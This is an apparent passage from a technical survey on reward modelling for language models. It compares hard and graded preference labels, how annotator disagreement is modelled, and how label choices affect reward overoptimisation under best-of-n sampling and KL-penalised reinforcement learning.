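An evaluator can also hold out votes, training on some annotators' judgements of a pair and testing on the others'. Kaufmann and colleagues draw one of MultiPref's four annotations at random for training, which in an ordinary hard-label run would leave three for such a test. Testing on held-out votes shows whether a model has learned how annotators split on a pair or just the votes it was given. It is a weak test of how the model handles new text, because a model that has memorised a pair's training votes will predict the remaining ones fairly well.

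Predicting the preferences of held-out annotators is the hardest test, because a new group may have different preferences. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares the judgements of the two crowdworkers and two experts who rated each MultiPref pair. Under the study's rule for ties, the two groups preferred opposite responses on 29.8% of items, but their rankings of the six language models in the dataset were the same. Some of those reversals must be chance, because each group has only two votes per item. If 60% of a population prefers one response, two unanimous groups of two annotators from that population would pick opposite winners 43% of the time.

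Some tests on held-out people first adapt the model to each person. *CoPL* (2025) takes 8 or 16 annotations from each of 100 new users, then tests the adapted model on 50 more pairs per user. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) runs a similar test with public reward models standing in for users. The agreement ceiling does not apply to these methods, because a model that predicts which response each user prefers could in principle agree with all of them, even on a pair that splits them 60–40.

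### How reward models score disputed pairs

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed evidence on human disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues released the individual annotations behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Previously, HelpSteer2's ratings had been public only in aggregate. They counted a pair as disputed if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

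Zhang and colleagues sorted samples of these disputes by cause, allowing several causes per pair. Length was the most common, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. For example, one MultiPref user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and annotators had to choose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. Hallucinations and other errors played a part in 14% and 24% of the samples, respectively, so mistakes do not explain most of the disputes. The samples were small and the categories involve judgement. Still, a dispute over length is likely to recur with new annotators, so a model trained on vote shares could learn to predict it.

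Zhang and colleagues then trained 8-billion-parameter Llama reward models on either the majority label for each pair or every annotator's label as a separate example. They tested the models on 500 held-out pairs per dataset. The figures below are the average probability that each Bradley-Terry model gave to the response it scored higher.

| Held-out pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all votes |
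|---|---|---|---|---|
| No annotator rejected the majority's choice | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Most annotators called it a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

Training on all the votes made the models less confident, as the theory predicts. The drop was larger on MultiPref, where annotators agreed less. Zhang and colleagues did not measure calibration error, so these results don't show whether the all-votes models were better calibrated. A prediction of 0.67 for pairs with unanimous votes may be less of an underestimate than it looks, because part of that unanimity is luck. A pair with a true split of 75–25 gets four matching votes 32% of the time.

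Zhang and colleagues found that both kinds of training produced similar reward differences on disputed and agreed pairs. They also trained regression models, which predict helpfulness on a five-point scale. When trained on averaged ratings, these models predicted a gap between the two responses of 1.57 points on agreed pairs, 1.22 on disputed pairs and 0.86 on ties. On pairs where annotators strongly preferred opposite responses, the gap was 1.34, larger than for disputed pairs in general.

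A small reward difference can represent a 60–40 split, so the Bradley-Terry formula does not make this result inevitable. A single score difference cannot distinguish a pair that nobody cares about from a pair that divides people sharply, because both should have a difference near zero. But the models in this experiment failed at the easier task of separating disputed pairs from agreed ones. Roughly ten thousand pairs may be too few to learn which texts will divide people.

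### Adding a variance to the reward

Zhang and colleagues instead propose giving each response a mean reward and a variance. The difference between two responses' rewards then has a distribution, which fixed cut-points divide into grades. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training fits the predicted share of each grade to the share of annotators who chose it.

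Suppose A's mean reward is 0.3 higher than B's. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts that about 74% of people will call the pair a tie and 25% will slightly prefer A. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that 27% will significantly prefer A and 18% will significantly prefer B. The ordinal loss cannot represent this contrast because it uses the same spread for every pair.

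Zhang and colleagues tested how accurately each model predicted individual annotators' labels and how well it identified disputed pairs, on which annotators significantly preferred opposite responses. They measured the second task by AUROC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen disputed pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen undisputed one. Guessing scores 0.5. For single-score models, they treated a smaller reward difference between the two responses as a sign of dispute.

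| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all votes | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, winner only | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, graded | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Distribution over five-point ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

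The graded model ranks responses about as accurately as either Bradley-Terry model and detects disputes better, a benefit that accuracy does not measure. The improvement is modest, and each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.04 if the test sets have similar proportions of strongly disputed pairs to the full datasets (11% in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2).

It is also hard to tell how much the grades contributed. The third row shows an earlier method that predicts a variance but learns only from which response won. On HelpSteer2, it detects disputes almost as well as the graded version (0.573 against 0.582). It is a weak baseline because its accuracy is very poor, and unlike the graded version, it treats the two rewards as independent. Still, much of the gain in detecting disputes may come from predicting a variance at all.

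The single-score models' results below 0.5 are probably due partly to the test itself. Two nearly identical responses get similar scores, which count as a sign of dispute in this test, but people rarely hold strong and opposite views about such pairs. Zhang and colleagues also used 500 development pairs to tune how the graded model's variance counts towards its dispute score, while the single-score models had nothing comparable to tune.

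### Margins from synthetic votes

Buying several human votes for every pair is expensive, so Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, tried using a language model to estimate disagreement. They asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to judge each training pair ten times, with random sampling so that its answers could vary. If k of the n judgements favour the first response, the margin is

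$$m = \frac{|k - n/2|}{n/2}$$

A 10–0 split gives a margin of 1, an 8–2 split gives 0.6 and a 5–5 split gives 0. The margin goes into the loss Meta used for Llama 2, with the human annotator's choice as the winner.

The margin uses an absolute value, so it does not reflect which response the synthetic judges preferred. If all ten reject the human's choice, the margin is still 1 and training pushes hardest towards that choice, even though such pairs are among those where there is most reason to doubt a single human label.

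Padmakumar and colleagues tested the method on 150 pairs, 25 from each of six datasets. Three annotators read each pair and estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response, and the researchers averaged their estimates. The table gives the correlation and the average absolute difference (on a scale from 0 to 1) between these averages and the reward models' predictions.

| Test pairs | Correlation, baseline | Correlation, with margin | Difference, baseline | Difference, with margin |
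|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the training datasets (100) | 0.734 | 0.749 | 0.218 | 0.198 |
| From other datasets (50) | 0.377 | 0.488 | 0.265 | 0.238 |
| Several correct answers possible (106) | 0.572 | 0.626 | 0.263 | 0.234 |
| One correct answer (44) | 0.802 | 0.799 | 0.163 | 0.158 |

The improvement appears where the method should help, on prompts with several acceptable answers, and it is larger on unfamiliar datasets. But the test used only 50 pairs, so a correlation of 0.377 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.11 to 0.59, which easily contains 0.488. The two models' errors are probably related, which would make the difference between them more certain than that interval suggests, but we don't know by how much. Results on individual datasets ranged from a gain of 0.186 to a loss of 0.040.

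The two models also differed in more than their loss. The baseline was a reward model that the Open Assistant project had already released, while Padmakumar and colleagues trained the margin model themselves on the same data and searched for a good learning rate. Retraining the baseline with the same learning-rate search would have isolated the effect of the margin. Training a model with the ten judgements as a soft label would also have been informative.

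These are also not held-out votes in the strict sense, because the annotators were predicting a population's preferences. Their average prediction could be wrong in a consistent direction. Padmakumar and colleagues say this approach was more reliable than asking annotators for their own preferences, which is plausible with only three people per pair. In training, ten samples from one language model may reflect that model's uncertainty rather than how much people differ.

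### Ensembles trained on vote shares

Halpern and colleagues combine reward functions into ensembles and use the weighted share that favours a response as its predicted vote share. They fit eight reward models one after another, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

If 60% of annotators prefer A to B, the first model might favour A, so the ensemble predicts 100% and is off by 40 points. The second model trains on that error, which pushes it towards B. The procedure then adjusts both models' weights to reduce the error over all training pairs. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the ensemble reproduces the split exactly. Later models concentrate on the pairs with the largest remaining errors.

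The tests used held-out prompts from four datasets. Three have human votes, and the fourth, PersonalLLM, uses scores from ten reward models instead. Halpern and colleagues found that, on every dataset, two to four reward models were enough for a lower squared error than the best possible single reward model. Most of the improvement came from the first six reward models.

That single model is a theoretical baseline that always picks the majority's response. The calculation puts it at an unusual disadvantage by treating its prediction as 100% however small the reward difference. On a pair where annotators split 60–40, its squared error is 0.16, while a Bradley-Terry model that implied a probability of 0.6 would have an error of zero.

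A constant prediction of 50% sometimes beats this baseline. If the majority's share on a pair is p, the baseline's squared error is (1 − p)² and the constant prediction's is (p − 0.5)², a difference of 0.75 − p. The constant prediction therefore has a lower average error on any dataset where the majority's average share is below 75%. With the averages that Halpern and colleagues report, its error would be lower by about 0.12 on MultiPref and 0.01 on HelpSteer2. It would be higher by 0.09 on the Reddit summaries, so the ensemble's result there is more impressive.

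The experiment shows that several reward functions can represent disagreement that one function's ranking cannot. It does not test whether they also do better than one function's probabilities. Halpern and colleagues had most of what they needed to test this, because the first member of each ensemble is trained to predict vote shares using the logistic function of its reward difference, and they could have scored those predictions against the held-out shares. An ensemble should have some advantage, since it can fit sets of preferences whose implied reward differences are not additive, but the size of that advantage is unknown.

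### Ten votes on one pair or one vote on ten

A project with a fixed budget has to choose between collecting several votes per pair and labelling more pairs. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the two options, using 50,000 votes for each. They trained model judges, which, unlike reward models, read both responses together and write out a probability that one is better.

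One version learned to imitate text that contained the vote share, using 5,000 pairs with ten votes each. The other learned through reinforcement learning, using 50,000 pairs with one vote each. It wrote a probability, p, and received a higher reward the closer p was to the vote, y, which was 1 or 0. With the Brier reward, 1 − (p − y)², the expected reward is highest when p equals the true vote share, even though no training example contains that share.

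Li and colleagues fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, then tested them on 1,000 new pairs with ten votes each. The votes came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answered each time as a randomly chosen persona. The table gives squared error against the vote share and agreement with the majority vote.

| Method | Gemma squared error | Gemma ECE | Gemma agreement | Qwen squared error | Qwen ECE | Qwen agreement |
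|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning, temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.083 | 81% | 0.117 | 0.153 | 74% |
| Ten votes on each of 5,000 pairs | 0.097 | 0.097 | 83% | 0.114 | 0.134 | 83% |
| One vote on each of 50,000 pairs, Brier reward | 0.076 | 0.088 | 87% | 0.089 | 0.102 | 86% |
| One vote on each of 50,000 pairs, log reward | 0.093 | 0.114 | 85% | 0.119 | 0.147 | 82% |

With the Brier reward, single votes did better than vote shares on every measure for both models. Li and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of prompts. Their explanation fits the theory, since both kinds of label have the same optimum.

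However, the training methods also differed, and the log reward results show how much this matters. The log reward used the same single votes but did worse than vote shares on every measure for Qwen and had a higher ECE for Gemma. Imitation may also be a poor way to learn from a vote share. Its loss treats the number as text, so when the target is 0.6, it doesn't inherently penalise an answer of 0.1 more than one of 0.7. Training on vote shares with the Brier reward would have separated the effect of the labels from that of the method.

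Temperature scaling, which adjusts one number in the original model, also did surprisingly well. For Gemma, it gave the lowest ECE in the table and a lower squared error than training on vote shares. Fine-tuning on single votes with the Brier reward still predicted the shares more closely, so the model must have learned something about individual pairs that rescaling could not provide.

The only test against human labels used PandaLM, 1,000 examples that three people had each labelled. The Gemma judge agreed with the human majority on 73.2% of them after training on single votes with the Brier reward, and on 68.6% after training on vote shares. For Qwen, the figures were 73.0% and 70.3%. Li and colleagues did not compare the predicted probabilities with the three human votes, so their evidence about splits of opinion comes only from Gemini's personas.

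### Does a stronger preference mean a more common one?

Soft labels based on strength ratings can match held-out votes only if strongly stated preferences are usually more widely shared. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tests this on HelpSteer3, where three to five people rated each pair. It withholds one annotator's rating and checks whether that person is more likely to agree with the others when their ratings are stronger. It finds that strength is relevant to agreement, but does not establish that the grades are equally spaced or can serve as probabilities.

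The predictor uses several annotators' ratings, so a high value may partly reflect agreement among them. This makes it weaker evidence about what a single person means by "much better". This kind of test can also easily go wrong. When the same audit compared the combined HelpSteer3 label with the annotations used to build it, agreement was 100% at every strength because the filtering had already removed all disagreement.

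The agreement statistics for HelpSteer2 do not settle the question. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.489 for the raw ratings. Kappa compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. This version squares the distance between ratings, so two "much better" ratings in opposite directions count nine times as heavily as two "slightly better" ratings in opposite directions. The statistic therefore combines agreement on direction with agreement on strength. If the three strengths were equally common and assigned at random, but any two annotators agreed on the winner 79% of the time, kappa would still be about 0.49.

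Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.890 for HelpSteer3, but they calculated it after removing outlying ratings and pairs with large disagreements, so it cannot show how preference strength relates to the original votes.

Strong preferences certainly do not guarantee agreement. In Zhang and colleagues' data, annotators significantly preferred opposite responses on 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, which is more than half of the disputed pairs. For MultiPref the figure was 11%, a little over a quarter of the disputed pairs. (The HelpSteer2 strengths in this analysis are differences between separate helpfulness ratings, not direct statements of preference.)

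There is indirect evidence that stronger preferences tend to be more widely shared. Meta's reward model for Llama 2, even when trained without a margin, matched the annotator's choice far more often on "significantly better" pairs than on "slightly better" ones. This inference assumes that the model roughly represents what other annotators would choose. The rates also reflect the model's own mistakes, so they are not estimates of the share of annotators who would choose each response.

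How well a fixed scale such as 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 works depends heavily on how closely preference strength is related to agreement. In the extreme case where the two are unrelated and the four grades are equally common, the average label for an annotator's preferred response is 0.80 on every pair. Averaged over all annotators, a pair on which everyone prefers A gets a label of 0.80, a 90–10 pair gets 0.74 and a 60–40 pair gets 0.56. This is the same target as label smoothing, with some extra noise, and the resulting model would be underconfident about new votes on every pair that is not evenly split.

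A researcher could use MultiPref to see how far real ratings are from that extreme. They could take each annotator's rating, clear or slight, and count how many of the pair's other three annotators chose the same response. Papers that build vote shares from this dataset tend to discard the distinction between clear and slight preferences. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), for example, counts either kind as one vote and splits a tie equally between the two responses.

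## How label grading could change overoptimisation

Finding where the gold reward peaks would require people to judge thousands of responses at every stage of optimisation. That is too expensive for most experiments, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges. Most later tests of overoptimisation follow their protocol, and their fitted curves give a precise meaning to the claim that grading makes a reward model harder to overoptimise.

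### The gold-reward protocol

Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project as the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, with both responses in each pair written by a policy for the same prompt. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and plotted the proxy and gold scores against KL divergence from the starting policy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is usually much larger than the proxies so that they can't fully capture it, just as a finite network can't fully capture human preferences.

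Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. The gold reward R followed one curve under best-of-n and another under reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

R is zero for the starting policy. The coefficient α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how quickly the gains shrink and reverse. Both coefficients depend on the proxy and the optimisation method. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so drawing 1,000 responses gives about 5.9. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, with GPT-4 win rates in place of gold reward.

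To reduce overoptimisation, a graded label would have to raise α or lower β. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward is α²/(4β). This table uses invented coefficients to show what a 10% improvement in either would do:

| Proxy | Gold reward at n = 16 | Peak gold reward | n at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1.0, β = 0.20 | 0.99 | 1.25 | 1,400 |
| α = 1.1, β = 0.20 | 1.12 | 1.51 | 5,200 |
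| α = 1.0, β = 0.18 | 1.02 | 1.39 | 6,100 |

A lower β makes little visible difference at n = 16, so an experiment that stops there could miss a real gain in robustness or mistake a higher α for one.

Gao and colleagues connect the coefficients α and β to different kinds of error. If the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, optimisation selects partly for noise. With a gold variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.5, each extra unit of proxy reward adds 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67, units of gold reward. This lowers α, but it can't make the gold reward fall. They attribute the fall, and most of β, to responses unlike the training data, where the proxy's scores no longer track quality.

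Their training labels were deterministic, so graded labels would add the size of each gap but would have no label noise to remove. If the hard labels are instead drawn at random from the gold model's implied probabilities, graded labels add the size of each gap and also remove label noise. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* labelled 300,000 pairs both ways, and 33.6% of the sampled labels disagreed with the deterministic ones. The gold model can also supply its exact implied probability as a soft label, which no human annotator can do, so the protocol tests graded labels of unusually high quality.

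### Reward scale and the KL penalty

In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \eta\,\text{KL}$$

where r is the proxy reward and η is the weight on the penalty. If every reward is c times as large, the objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[c\,r] - \eta\,\text{KL} = c\left(\mathbb{E}[r] - \frac{\eta}{c}\,\text{KL}\right)$$

The factor c outside the brackets does not change which policy is best. Multiplying the rewards by c therefore has the same effect as dividing η by c. The formula for the best policy gives the same result:

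$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\eta}$$

Here π₀(y) is the starting policy's probability of producing response y. Rewards enter only through the ratio r/η.

Suppose a starting policy produces responses A and B equally often, and 75% of people prefer A. A calibrated reward model scores A 1.1 higher than B, so with η = 1 the trained policy produces A 75% of the time, at a KL divergence of 0.13. A constant margin of 1 raises the score difference to 1.78, so with the same η the policy produces A 86% of the time, at a KL divergence of 0.28. Raising η to 1.62 restores the first policy.

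The developer who keeps η fixed has optimised harder with the second model, and the apparent effect depends on where the run stops. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the reinforcement learning curve gives a gold reward of 1.35 at a KL divergence of 3, 1.79 at 20, and 1.40 at 60. Larger rewards could move a run from 3 to 20 and appear to help, or from 20 to 60 and appear to cause overoptimisation, even though the reward model ranks every response as before.

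When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, they found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty therefore acted like stopping earlier, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. Their main runs used no penalty. In that case the scale of the rewards probably makes no difference, because Adam, the optimiser they used, largely cancels any constant factor.

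A fair comparison of two losses therefore needs runs at several values of η, with gold reward compared at equal KL divergence. Normalising the rewards to the same spread before training takes less compute, but two normalised models can still move the policy by different amounts. Comparisons at equal KL are meaningful only within one optimisation method, because reinforcement learning needs far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same proxy reward.

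This limits what better calibration can achieve. If dividing a hard-label model's rewards by a single temperature would make it match the graded model, the two models lead to the same set of policies as η varies. Once the developer has tuned η for each, neither is harder to overoptimise. Under best-of-n, the two select the same responses without any tuning. The graded model might still reduce the tuning needed, because an η chosen for one calibrated model is more likely to work for another.

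### When the gaps matter as well as the order

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, because its purpose is to identify good ones. *RRC* (2026) argues that reward differences should also be proportional to differences in quality, because they determine the size of the policy's updates. The first argument holds for best-of-n sampling, but the second is persuasive when the policy is trained with a KL penalty.

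For each prompt, a starting policy produces a better and a worse response equally often. The gap in gold reward is 0.2 on the first prompt and 2 on the second. One reward model gives both pairs a difference of 1.1, while another gives differences in proportion to the gold gaps. Both rank every response correctly. If η is set separately for each model so that the average KL divergence is 0.13, the results are as follows:

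| Reward model | Better response, prompt 1 | Better response, prompt 2 | Average gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal differences | 75% | 75% | 0.28 |
| Proportional differences | 54% | 84% | 0.35 |

The second policy gains about a quarter more gold reward from the same movement because it changes most where changes raise gold reward most. No single temperature could turn the first reward model into the second. Graded labels could therefore help reinforcement learning even without changing any ranking, provided the grades measure the same thing as the gold reward. If the gold reward is a judgement of quality, strength ratings may work better than vote shares, since everyone can vote for a response that is only trivially better.

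This advantage is in how much the policy gains from a given amount of movement. Both reward models in the example rank the responses correctly, so optimising against either would never lower the gold reward. To resist overoptimisation, a reward model must make fewer serious errors on the responses it scores highest.

### Extreme rewards from thin evidence

A single comparison can cause serious errors. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, give an example with three possible responses whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first response with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the third response has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, the data contain no losses to limit its reward, so its score rises above the others without bound as training continues. A policy that optimises hard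 against these scores then always produces the third response and gets a gold reward of zero.

Ten votes on the rare pair would nearly remove the problem. The third response would win a majority only about 3% of the time. The votes would be unanimous about 4% of the time, almost always in favour of the better response, and the reward difference would then have no finite limit.

A strength rating from one annotator helps less. If "slightly better" becomes a soft label of 0.75, the third response still comes out ahead 27% of the time, and best-of-n would still choose it over the other two, but its lead is 1.1 instead of unlimited. The smaller lead matters when there are more responses, because one with strong evidence behind it can now score higher. Shrinking the reward gap between one weakly supported pair can therefore change the overall ranking, whereas dividing every reward by the same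 number cannot.

Zhu and colleagues propose soft labels that contain no human grades. After each pass over the data, their method moves every label part of the way towards the model's prediction. On pairs with many comparisons, the rewards reach the right values before the labels have moved much, but on pairs with few comparisons, the labels drift towards 0.5 first, so the rewards stay close together. The protection against overoptimisation therefore depends on how much evidence there is for each pair, which a count of votes records but a strength rating does not.

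Stopping training early gives similar protection with hard labels. Zhu and colleagues show that if all responses start with equal rewards, a response's score after one gradient step depends on its wins minus its losses, so one lucky win raises its score only slightly. Developers who train for a single pass over the data, as Meta did for Llama 2, already get some of this benefit.

Sun and colleagues point out that almost every pair in real datasets is rare, and the model has to generalise from similar texts. In practice, evidence is thin for kinds of response with few examples, such as answers in an unusual format. Ten votes on a single unusual answer would make its label more reliable, but might not help the model score the next unusual answer.

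*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail completely when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially as they get larger. Some policies then earn arbitrarily high proxy reward while being no more useful than the starting model. When errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty can bring arbitrarily large real gains. Limiting the rewards on poorly supported responses might turn a heavy tail into a light one, but dividing all rewards by a constant would not. However, the tails of the existing reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured looked light already, so grading may do little to reduce overoptimisation in this way.

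### Noisy labels

A graded label that averages several votes also has less random error than one vote. If less of that error reaches the reward model, optimisation selects less for noise and α should rise. This would increase the gold reward even at small n. Averaging does not remove errors that annotators share. If most people choose long answers because they look thorough, a label averaged from ten votes will still favour long answers, and will measure that preference more precisely than one vote.

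*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* gives a theoretical limit on what any labels can achieve. In its model, the gold rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. A dataset contains M compared pairs, and each response suits a given prompt with probability p. No policy within a KL budget K can improve its expected gold reward by more than

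$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The second term in the brackets limits the gain because there are at most 2M compared responses to choose from, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The proof would still work if the policy knew the exact gold reward of every compared response, so replacing hard labels with graded ones cannot raise the limit. Graded labels can only bring the policy closer to it, and with enough well-chosen comparisons, hard labels already come within a factor of about 1.4, even when they are noisy. For smaller datasets, the constant depends on the noise, so graded labels could help more.

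The same formula suggests that buying several votes per pair lowers the limit only slightly. Suppose the KL budget is large and a project collects five votes on each of 60,000 pairs instead of one vote on each of 300,000. The limit falls by about 6% if every response suits every prompt, and by 10% if one response in a hundred does. In experiments with real reward models, the peak gold reward did grow roughly with the square root of log M.

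However, the theory leaves out generalisation. It assumes that comparing two responses gives no information about a third, but a real reward model is useful only because it can score new text. Adding pairs may therefore help more than the formula implies, since variety helps the model generalise.

### Flat rewards and slow learning

Soft targets could also make a reward model a worse guide for reinforcement learning if they lower reward variance, which is the variance of the reward over the responses a policy currently produces to a prompt. If those responses all score about the same, the policy gets almost no signal about which to make more likely. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement, proportional to the inverse cube root of the variance. Cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this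 bound, however accurately the reward model ranks responses.

They tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, using an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth. Five proxy reward models were trained on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and UltraFeedback responses. A sixth reward model kept the ground truth's ranking but shrank the gaps between rewards. All the rewards were on the same scale before policy training began.

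| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, policy's responses only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, UltraFeedback only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed model raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies. In the first couple of passes over the prompts, training on one proxy even raised it more than training on the ground truth. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of them built to be accurate but have low variance, so they do not show that accuracy is generally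 harmful.

Soft labels below 1 shrink reward differences. Shrinking them all equally is harmless, since normalisation or a smaller η restores the scale, but uneven shrinkage is a danger. Suppose annotators split 60–40 on one pair of responses and 95–5 on another, and the hard label for each is the majority's choice. Long training on the hard labels keeps widening both reward gaps, while training on vote shares holds them at 0.4 and 2.9. If a policy's typical responses to a prompt are all close calls, the soft-label model gives the policy only small differences to learn from, even after normalisation. The soft-label model should have little of this disadvantage relative to a model trained on individual votes, because those votes lead to the same calibrated gaps.

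A reward model can look robust only because the policy trained on it learns slowly. After a fixed number of training steps, a policy trained on flat rewards has moved less, so it may not yet have reached the point where the gold reward falls. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, the proxies that gave faster early gains also levelled off sooner and sometimes declined. Comparing policies at equal KL divergence, and continuing past the peak in gold reward, would distinguish a more robust reward model from a slower policy. Best-of-n avoids the issue, since a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

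### Responses the policy has yet to produce

Graded labels could help most by improving how the reward model ranks responses far from the training data, since these responses are the main cause of a falling gold reward. This improvement is also the hardest to get from labels on existing pairs. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues say in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that RLHF assumes a reward model can generalise from the collected data to the policy's responses, which differ from that data.

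Gao and colleagues give an example of this assumption failing with a 12-million-parameter proxy. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy's top choice among 10 responses was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. Its top choice among 100 was an answer about a tornado full of debris, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. Changing a training label from 1 to 0.9 on some other pair would do very little to correct the proxy's score for the tornado answer.

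Grades can still influence such scores through features that many responses share. Suppose a reward model learns that correctness is worth 2 points and every extra 100 words is worth 0.3. An incorrect answer can then beat a correct one by being 700 words longer. If length mostly decides preferences that people rate as slight, a model trained on those ratings might learn 0.1 per 100 words instead, and the incorrect answer would need more than 2,000 extra words. The policy would have to move further before padding lets incorrect answers outscore correct ones, which would appear as a lower β. But suppose people like extra detail up to 300 words and dislike it beyond that. If no training response exceeds 300 words, the model can't learn the turning point from either kind of label.

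Collecting new comparisons of the policy's latest responses addresses this directly. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same total movement into k rounds, and training a new reward model for each, adds βd log k to the final gold reward, assuming that α and β stay the same in every round. Razin and colleagues raised their proxies' accuracy on the policy's own responses from 58.7% to 66.0% by training on those responses instead of UltraFeedback pairs. They used the same ground-truth model for the preferences and the same Bradley-Terry loss in both cases, so the gain came from the choice of responses.

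## Results from policy optimisation experiments

Researchers have trained policies on graded labels in two ways. Some train a reward model and then use reinforcement learning to optimise a policy against its scores. Others train the policy directly on preference pairs, with direct preference optimisation (DPO) or a related method. Reinforcement learning is the closer test of whether grading makes a reward model harder to overoptimise, because the policy generates new responses and can learn to produce ones that the reward model overrates. Ordinary DPO uses only existing pairs and has no separate reward model to exploit, although too much training can still make the policy's responses worse.

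### Reinforcement learning against softened rewards

Iterative data smoothing is a 2024 method that moves each label towards the reward model's own prediction. In their work on this method, Zhu and colleagues derive an exact formula for how true reward changes as a policy changes, given a small set of possible responses. The formula can be used to trace the damage from one misleading label.

In their example, three responses have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Suppose the starting policy produces each of the first two 49% of the time and the third 2% of the time. The reward model scores the first two correctly, but one unlucky hard label has raised the third response's score to 3. With smoothing, a single comparison hardly changes the scores, so suppose the third response gets 0.5 instead. The table shows the best policy for each reward model as the weight on the KL penalty, η, falls.

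| 1/η | KL, hard label | True reward, hard label | KL, smoothed | True reward, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 0.8 | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 2.07 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 3.48 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.94 |

With the hard label, the true reward rises a little and then collapses as the policy concentrates on the third response, whereas it keeps rising with smoothing. Zhu and colleagues report that their method also improved reward training in simulations and with neural networks. The method's soft labels contain no human grades, so any gain comes from restraining poorly supported rewards.

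Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, also derived their grades from hard labels, then used the resulting reward models in reinforcement learning. They trained ten reward models on the same pairs in different orders and took the average difference between the chosen and rejected responses' rewards as each pair's preference strength. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, by an overlapping team, bases its continuous margins on the same kind of estimate.

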